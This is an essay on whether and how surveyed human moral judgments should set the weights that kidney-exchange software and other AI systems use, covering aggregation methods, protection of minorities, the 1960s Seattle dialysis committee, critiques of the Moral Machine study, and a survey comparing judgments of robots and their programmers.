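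In principle, the size of the scores can change which solution is chosen. For example, one solution might help a patient of the highest-scoring type and a patient of the lowest-scoring type, while another helps two patients of the second-highest type. With the original scores, the first solution wins by 1.003 to 0.472, but with evenly spaced scores the second wins by 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases evidently made little difference in the simulations. An exchange that weighed scores against the number of transplants would need a much better justification for the size of the scores.

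One way to get it is to ask people about the overall results of a policy rather than about pairs of patients. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) takes this approach. About 40 comparisons per person were enough to learn how people value different results, and software then searched for an allocation policy that would produce results they value. The policy achieved 95 per cent of the value possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy. Since both policies were scored using the learned values, a policy designed for other goals was bound to do worse. But asking about overall results lets people say how many extra deaths they would accept for a fairer distribution, which no choice between two patients can reveal.

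### Asking the people affected

The Pittsburgh food charity 412 Food Rescue has used a system of this kind to decide which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries, should receive each donation. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues built the system, called WeBuildAI. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the decisions: donors, recipient organisations, the volunteers who deliver the food and the charity's employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and their individual models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy.

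These voters knew the work and took the questions seriously, which makes their models more credible than those of anonymous visitors who gave 14 answers each. Mistakes also do less harm here than in kidney allocation, where a patient who misses one kidney may die before another is offered. A food pantry that misses one donation can receive the next, so the effects of a mistake or an unusual priority may even out over a month.

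The US transplant network has instead asked the public to comment on changes proposed by the committees that set the weights for its kidney exchange. A 2015 proposal, for example, would have taken into account antibodies that make a patient hard to match and whether a pair had been in a failed exchange, where the donor gave a kidney but the patient never received one. The public could object, but the committee chose the factors and suggested the weights.

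In 2022 the network asked the public to compare possible factors in kidney allocation two at a time and say which was more important and by how much. Such answers can be converted into weights. If somebody rates medical urgency as twice as important as waiting time, and waiting time as three times as important as distance from the donor's hospital, the weights are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, or 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The network's committees took the results into account but did not have to follow them.

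This is quicker than asking people to choose between patients, and anyone can see how an answer affects the weights. The drawback, as with other direct questions about importance, is that it doesn't specify how much the patients differ. A transplant network could also ask people to choose between patients, as the food charity did with recipients, and look into any factor for which the two methods give different results.

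### When the minority keeps losing

Any method of combining judgments will disappoint somebody, but some methods repeatedly disappoint the same people. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines this risk for the averaging method of Noothigattu and colleagues, in a population with a majority and a minority.

The risk is easy to calculate in a simple case. Draw each group's weights for two features as an arrow, with both arrows the same length and an angle θ between them. Let α be the minority's share of the population. The average lies at an angle φ from the majority's arrow, where

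tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

If all kinds of cases are equally common, the minority gets its way in a fraction φ/θ of the cases on which the groups disagree. This fraction shrinks as the angle θ between the groups grows. For a minority of 30 per cent, it falls from about 26 per cent at 90 degrees to about 13 per cent at 150 degrees.

A separate vote on every case would be even harsher on the minority, which would lose every dispute. A lottery would let the minority win 30 per cent of disputes on average.

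Dishonest answers can make averaging as harsh on the minority as voting. If the majority knows the minority's weights, it can exaggerate its own in the opposite direction until the average points exactly where the majority wants. This is always possible when everyone's weight vector has the same length, because the majority has more of them. The minority can exaggerate in response, but the majority can then adjust again.

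*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* notes that crowdsourced dilemmas strip away context and local knowledge, and suggests that people with conflicting values may need ways to debate and reconcile them rather than a better formula for combining their answers. A survey could allow for this by showing each group the other's reasons and asking the questions again. Debate might narrow a disagreement that rests on different beliefs about, say, how drinkers fare after a transplant, but someone would still have to combine the answers where people continued to disagree.

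Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a more mechanical safeguard, a floor on each person's satisfaction. The software still maximises total satisfaction, but gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested this on 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot replies. The policy that maximised total satisfaction, training on pooled answers and the lottery all left some people worse off than random choices would have. Setting a floor prevented this, but the higher the floor, the more average satisfaction fell. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people with unusual preferences.

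In kidney allocation, however, most of the people whose preferences are counted don't need a kidney themselves. A floor of this kind protects a nurse from a policy she finds deeply wrong, but it doesn't protect a 70-year-old drinker with type O blood, whom all three nurses might agree to put last. Protecting him would require a different rule, such as a minimum chance of a transplant for every type of patient, and the hospital would have to adopt it even if most respondents opposed it.

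### Choices that no vote can make

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions, should guide how AI systems deal with conflicting human feedback. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, reply that this approach can't avoid the moral disputes that make a vote attractive. Someone must still decide whose views count, how to measure them and which procedure to use, and Baum and Slavkovik regard each of these as a moral decision.

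They also point out that adding up the considerations for and against an act is a different task from adding up people's opinions. Even the final totals don't settle which acts are permissible. In their example, a program decides whether to censor a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Suppose censoring it scores 3 points and leaving it online scores 4. If any act that scores above zero is permissible, the program may do either, but if only the best option is permissible, it must leave the photograph online. Similarly, A's lead of 40 points to 33⅓ among the three nurses doesn't show whether giving the kidney to B would be wrong or would be permissible but second best.

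Baum and Slavkovik are right that no rule is neutral, as the nurses' case shows. Social choice theory is still useful because it can show which rules reward exaggeration and which shut out a minority. People who disagree about drinking might also agree that one vote each, or a lottery, is a fair way to decide. But they might not, and voting on which rule to use would itself require a rule.

*Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (August 2026) examines three choices that developers make before anyone votes: which features to include, which voters to sample and how to frame the questions. Each choice could change the result for the three nurses.

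- **Features:** Suppose A has young children, and every nurse would give him 10 points for that. If the survey mentions the children, all three nurses prefer A and every method gives him the kidney. If it doesn't, a vote gives the kidney to B.
- **Voters:** A fourth nurse who subtracts 13 points for each daily drink would raise the average to 8¼ points. The averaging method would then choose B instead of A.
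- **Framing:** The two nurses who prefer B are close to a tie. If the survey lets them flip a coin, they may well do so, and the only vote for a particular patient would then go to A.

Adding the children had the largest effect, since it made every method agree. A developer who wanted a certain outcome could do more by editing the list of features than by choosing between an average and a vote, and fewer people would notice. The software that selects the next question also has an influence, because it can determine who gets asked, as Stanford's course materials *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* point out.

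A committee that sets weights without a survey faces the same choices. It decides which factors to discuss, its members are a small and unusual sample of voters, and whoever drafts the agenda frames the questions. A survey's advantage is that other people can repeat it. If a hospital publishes the questions, the anonymous answers and the code, a patients' group can leave out a feature, give doctors less weight or replace the average with a vote, and see which patients would gain or lose.

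## Whether surveyed judgments should guide a machine at all

Even if a model predicts people's judgments well, a hospital can ask why those judgments should affect who gets a kidney. The case for using them has four premises:

1. People who may need a transplant, and people who pay for transplants through taxes or insurance, have a claim to be heard about the rules.
2. What people judge to be right is some evidence of what is right.
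3. Somebody has to set the weights, and at present committees set them with little outside scrutiny.
4. Anyone can inspect a model with explicit weights, criticise it and propose changes.

If these are true, hospitals and kidney exchanges have good reason to let models of surveyed judgments inform their rules.

The argument depends most on the third premise. The first supports consulting people, but a public meeting would also consult them. Philosophers dispute the second, and the fourth is just as true of a table of points that an official made up. But if somebody has to set the weights, critics must show that surveys do worse than the alternative, which has serious faults. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write that members of hospital ethics committees rarely have time to study the information, may listen to some colleagues more than others, and risk groupthink. Experts' values also often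 differ from those of the local community.

### The Seattle committee

In 1960 the Seattle physician Belding Scribner invented a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, which made long-term dialysis possible. There were very few machines, and treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient. From 1961, seven anonymous volunteers chose who would be treated from among the patients doctors had found medically suitable. Alexander (1962) described them in *LIFE* magazine as a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. One of the doctors who briefed them said "We really dumped it on them" and admitted that the volunteers had no guidelines.

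On the doctors' advice, the committee rejected children and anyone over 45. It also limited treatment to residents of Washington state, whose taxes had paid for the research. This residency rule, a version of the first premise, immediately excluded a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.

The committee then weighed sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, education and occupation, among other things. Alexander reconstructed one discussion from the members' memories. The surgeon saw a businessman's church work as a sign of moral strength. The housewife thought such strength would help him bear the treatment, and the lawyer answered that it would also help him endure a lingering death. The labour leader argued that a widow with six children had less chance of remarrying than a widow with three, which favoured treating an aircraft worker who had six children. The committee chose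 both men.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*, doctors and ethicists later found that middle-aged, middle-class white men had the best chance of acceptance. A 1968 law review article called the Pacific Northwest "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". The minister, John Darrah, said three decades later that the members had never been consciously aware of these biases.

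This history supports the third premise. The committee met in secret, so outsiders could not challenge the pattern, and the members did not notice it. A model fitted to their decisions might have shown them how much marriage or income counted. But six of the seven members were laypeople applying ordinary ideas about who deserves help. A survey of Seattle residents in 1961 might well have produced similar weights, and software would have applied them to every patient. Publishing a model makes an unjust weight easier to find, but people still have to recognise that it is unjust.

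### From what people judge to what is right

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to drawing moral conclusions from the model that Kim and colleagues fitted to Moral Machine answers. A car that followed the model would satisfy the respondents' preferences, which is different from doing what is right.

History gives reason to take the objection seriously. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that views about the inferiority of women and of other races were once widespread. Many people would probably also prefer to save members of their own ethnic group, and policymakers should ignore that preference, however strong. The philosopher John Harris goes further and calls the Moral Machine study "useless".

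Savulescu and his co-authors reply that there is no agreed moral theory to use instead. Moral theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, and the wording of a case can sway philosophers too. Ignoring the public would therefore risk "the tyranny of the unusual few". They think an intuition gives some support to a moral view unless the intuition turns out to come from prejudice, and that agreement across cultures adds to that support.

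How much support a survey majority gives a moral judgment depends on whether people's errors cancel out. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) discusses this using Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each person's chance is only 40 per cent, that figure falls to about 2 per cent. A large survey can therefore make a shared error look like a reliable result.

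Researchers can check a judgment about a photograph by finding out who is in it, but nobody has an independent way to check a disputed moral verdict. If a society glorifies youth, most of its members may be wrong to put younger patients first, and a model trained on their answers would repeat the mistake.

This defeats the claim that a large survey makes a controversial verdict authoritative. People's judgments may still be useful evidence, and the same objection applies to committees and philosophers, whose verdicts nobody can check either. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only to provide evidence. But a value that everyone shares could still be wrong, even after their corrections for ignorance, confusion and bias.

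People sometimes have reason to accept a decision they think is wrong because the procedure was fair, as when their candidate loses an election. Schuster and Kilov argue that training a model on survey answers doesn't give people this reason. Suppose the public disagrees about whether past substance abuse should affect a patient's place on a waiting list. Voters in a referendum can debate a stated policy and know what their votes mean, but people who judge pairs of invented patients don't know what rule a program will learn from their answers or how any one answer will affect it.

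That is a good reason not to put a trained model straight into use. However, the hybrid method can produce a rule short enough to publish. A hospital could announce that, according to the survey, each daily drink offsets being seven years younger, invite debate, and let an accountable board adopt, change or reject that weight. Any legitimacy the rule had would come from the board's decision, and the survey would only have supplied a proposal. A neural network that nobody can read is much less suitable for this, because the board couldn't tell what it was adopting.

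### One choice and a general policy

A nurse who gives a kidney to a 30-year-old instead of a 70-year-old judges one case, but software that copies her judgment applies it to every patient. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that this difference matters because an algorithm is a policy, and its overall effects may be unacceptable even if each choice looks reasonable.

Suppose self-driving cars always spared children at the expense of elderly people. Children could run around a supermarket car park safely, while elderly shoppers would be in constant danger from swerving cars. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. And if cars spared only people who crossed legally, people would be killed for jaywalking.

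Kidney policies can have similar side effects. If drinking before diagnosis lowers a patient's priority, patients have a reason to lie about it to doctors who need the truth. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, the tie-breaking scores mainly disadvantaged people whose blood types made them hard to match, an effect that survey respondents could not have foreseen from comparing two patients.

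But the simulations also suggest a remedy. Researchers can calculate how the surveyed weights would affect a whole waiting list, show people the result, and ask whether they would accept it. Participants in the heart transplant study described earlier answered questions about overall results from the start. Jaques's argument shows that people's answers about pairs of patients don't establish which policy they would support, but researchers can ask about that too.

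Even people's approval of a policy may not last once it applies to them. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 76 per cent of participants preferred self-driving cars to save the most lives. On a scale from 1 to 100, the same people rated their willingness to buy a car that protected them and their families at 50, and a car that might sacrifice them at 19. They also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to save the most lives. A kidney exchange depends on donors choosing to take part, so before adopting new weights it should ask them whether they would still join.

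The philosopher Hubert Etienne considers theories of computational social choice a great danger to democracies, according to Rigley's (2022) summary of his paper *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*. Etienne objects that Moral Machine visitors were disproportionately tech-savvy and gave their first reactions instead of reasoning, and that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". Surveys can reduce these problems by sampling more carefully, explaining the facts and giving people time to discuss them.

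He also argues that machines are not moral agents, so letting them make ethical decisions breaks the chain of responsibility. A better survey will not solve this. A surgeon who takes a program's advice is still responsible for the choice. If software breaks ties without a surgeon, the exchange has to name the people who adopted the weights and who can suspend them.

Studying dilemmas may also lead people to stop looking for ways to avoid them. Jaques would add guardrails and better crossings so that crashes rarely involve a choice of whom to hit. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review of a book that favours combining public opinion with moral theory, argues that cars should brake by default instead of swerving. In Seattle, residents raised money for more dialysis machines, and in 1972 Congress made patients with kidney failure eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme.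 A committee then no longer had to choose who would live. Donated kidneys are harder to supply than machines, so hospitals still need priorities, but a survey that offers only patient A or patient B can't measure how much the public would pay to shorten the waiting list.

### Popular judgments that may be unjust

The Moral Machine included doctors, businesspeople, homeless people and criminals, and so invited visitors to rank people by social value. Jaques objects that these labels reveal little about anyone's worth, since a doctor may have abused patients and a homeless man may be a war veteran. More fundamentally, she thinks it wrong to rank people this way because they are moral equals. The hybrid method lets people reject such features before they see any dilemmas, but that may not be enough, because in the first kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, more people said that a patient's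 contribution to society should count than said it should not.

A hospital could prohibit some features whatever the public thinks. An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry did this for automated driving in 2017. Under the rules in its report, any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution is "strictly prohibited" in unavoidable accidents. This overrides the widespread preference for sparing the young. However, *What should AI see?* (2022) notes that putting humans before animals, as most people do, agrees with the commission's seventh rule.

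The German prohibition would have to be changed to work for kidneys. A car in an emergency threatens people who all have a claim not to be hit. A hospital is distributing a benefit, and how much a patient benefits depends on their physical constitution. Taken literally, the rule would stop a hospital from considering whether a transplant is likely to succeed. But a hospital can easily adopt the ban on using gender and extend it to wealth and social status, since it can assess medical benefit without ranking patients by any of these.

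To decide which popular judgments to use, Savulescu and colleagues propose that policymakers first discard answers that depend on wording or passing moods, then check the rest against serious moral theories. The table shows how three theories apply to preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare. On the Kantian view, in the strict form they discuss, it is wrong to trade some people's rights for the good of others. On the utilitarian view, the right choice is the one that produces the most well-being. On the contractualist view, it is the one people would make if they didn't know which person in the accident they would be.

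| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | No | No | No |
| More people over fewer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Young over old | No | Yes | Probably, if the age gap is large |
| Non-disabled over disabled | No | Depends on how the disability affects well-being | Perhaps, if the disability is very severe |

Policymakers would drop the preference for women, however popular, because no theory supports it. Where the theories disagree, public opinion would have more influence. The public clearly favors saving the larger number. In a survey about intensive care, 107 of 109 people chose to save five patients instead of tossing a coin between the five and one other.

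This filter is sensible but less independent than it looks. Philosophers built the theories partly to fit common intuitions, so some agreement between the two is guaranteed. Someone also has to decide which theories are serious.

The filter doesn't settle how to treat past conduct, the most contested issue in the kidney surveys. Savulescu and colleagues note that contractualists can ask what people deserve, while utilitarians care only about the consequences of giving some people lower priority. Seattle's committee also disagreed about this. Darrah argued against barring people with criminal records because he thought what a person could still become mattered more, and the discussion ended there.

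A hospital can narrow the dispute over drinking by using a medical forecast to assess the risk to the new kidney. If people still want to rank former drinkers lower when the forecasts are equal, they are assigning blame, and the hospital must decide openly whether blame should affect who gets a kidney.

### Doctors, programs and the people who write them

Most kidney surveys ask who should get the kidney without saying whether a doctor or a program will decide. This omission matters if people hold the two to different standards. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) surveyed 1,002 US adults in August 2025 to test whether they do. Participants read about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting it onto a side rail would save the four but kill another miner.

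The researchers randomly assigned participants to judge a repairman at the switch, a repair robot, a robot described as programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers who program the robot. Participants said whether diverting the train (or programming the robot to do so) was permissible and whether it should happen.

| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
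| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, but were less willing to approve of sacrificing one miner when the description mentioned the engineers. The clearest difference was a gap of 13.4 percentage points between the robot and the engineers on what should happen (*p* = 0.001, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if there were no real difference).

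For kidney surveys, the most important comparison is between the human on the spot and the people who write the program, and the evidence of a difference between them is weaker. The gap was 8.2 points on what is permissible (*p* = 0.050) and 7.8 points on what should happen (*p* = 0.058). With about 250 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of this size. It would have needed about 540 per group to detect an eight-point gap four times out of five. The experiment therefore gives reason to suspect a double standard but does not establish one. In every group, a majority favoured diverting the train.

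Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Participants may have accepted a sacrifice in an emergency but objected to making it a standing rule, which is close to Jaques's distinction between a choice and a policy. They may instead have objected to leaving such a decision to a machine at all. In written comments, 12.4 per cent of those who judged the programmed robot mainly said that robots lack moral agency, compared with 5.6 per cent of those who judged the engineers. A different rule might satisfy people if the first explanation is right, but no choice of weights will if they object to a machine making the decision.

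Train accidents differ greatly from transplant decisions, but Chen and Xie also cite work by Kneer and Viehoff on scarce resources. In that work, people more often wanted fairness put ahead of the greatest total benefit when an AI system was deciding than when a human was. If that holds for kidneys, a survey about how doctors should allocate them would lead programmers to give too much weight to years of life gained and too little to waiting time or a lottery.

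Researchers can test whether the question's framing changes people's judgments by randomly asking each respondent one of three questions: what a doctor should do, what a program should do, or what rule a hospital should write into its software. A model that advises a surgeon needs answers to the first question, but a kidney exchange needs answers to the third. A survey that asks only about doctors doesn't provide those.

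The experiment also shows why the wording of a survey matters. Of the 333 people who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 said that it should happen anyway. They may have thought that saving four lives was the best option but still wronged the fifth person. In the general version of the hybrid method, respondents judge which act is wrong, while in the kidney version they judge who should get the organ. Some people would evidently give opposing answers to these two questions.

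### Preferences, values and the uses that remain

Some philosophers think preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), Li reviews this criticism, much of it from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. People may base their preferences on false information or adapt them to bad circumstances. For example, a patient who expects to be turned down for a transplant may stop wanting one. Pooling preferences can also hide what a role requires. Li gives the example of a hospital where nurses focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors focus on diagnosis and treatment. The critics would instead build each AI system for a particular purpose, around norms that the people affected can agree on.

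The hybrid method avoids some of this because it is built for one narrow purpose and collects people's judgments about what ought to count, rather than what they want for themselves.

Another choice is whether a system should follow people's stated views, as a political delegate would, or pursue what is good for them, as a trustee would (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *From Delegates to Trustees*). A model of the nurse's actual answers is like a delegate. Correcting it for the nurse's ignorance makes it more like a trustee and gives more power to whoever designs the corrections.

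Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, distinguish using predictions to inform policymakers from using them as part of the decision procedure, and predicting what people prefer from inferring what they value. Policymakers could use predictions to find likely objections to a policy, check their own beliefs about what the public will accept, and help justify a proposal. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) similarly treats such systems as tools for discovering where people agree, and warns against letting them make binding decisions.

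Only one of the objections would defeat the method as a source of moral guidance. Peter Singer, whom Savulescu and colleagues quote, suggests that "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". If he is right, a surgeon cannot learn what to do from a model of those judgments, however well it predicts them. But the case-by-case judgments of committees would be equally worthless, and a hospital would have to choose a moral theory without testing it against cases, which few hospitals could defend to their patients.

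The other objections restrict how people use the method:

- **Research:** None of them prevents psychologists from studying how people judge, as long as they don't present the results as what is right.
- **Advice:** A surgeon can consult a model of his own judgments without anyone else's consent to his values, but he may share the prejudices of his time. The hospital should therefore keep prohibited features out of the model, and he should be able to see which features drove the prediction.
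- **Tie-breaking:** An exchange needs more, because its software applies one rule to everybody. It should ask people about rules for software, simulate the effects on every group of patients, and have an accountable body adopt the weights.
- **Binding decisions:** The lack of an independent check on moral verdicts and the lack of a fair procedure both count against giving a model the final say merely because it predicts what most people would judge.

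The public seems to want a similar limit. *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* reports that people want a human to make the final decision when AI supports important decisions about them. In a kidney exchange, a staff member could review each proposed set of matches before any hospital acts on it, and could stop it but would have to record why.
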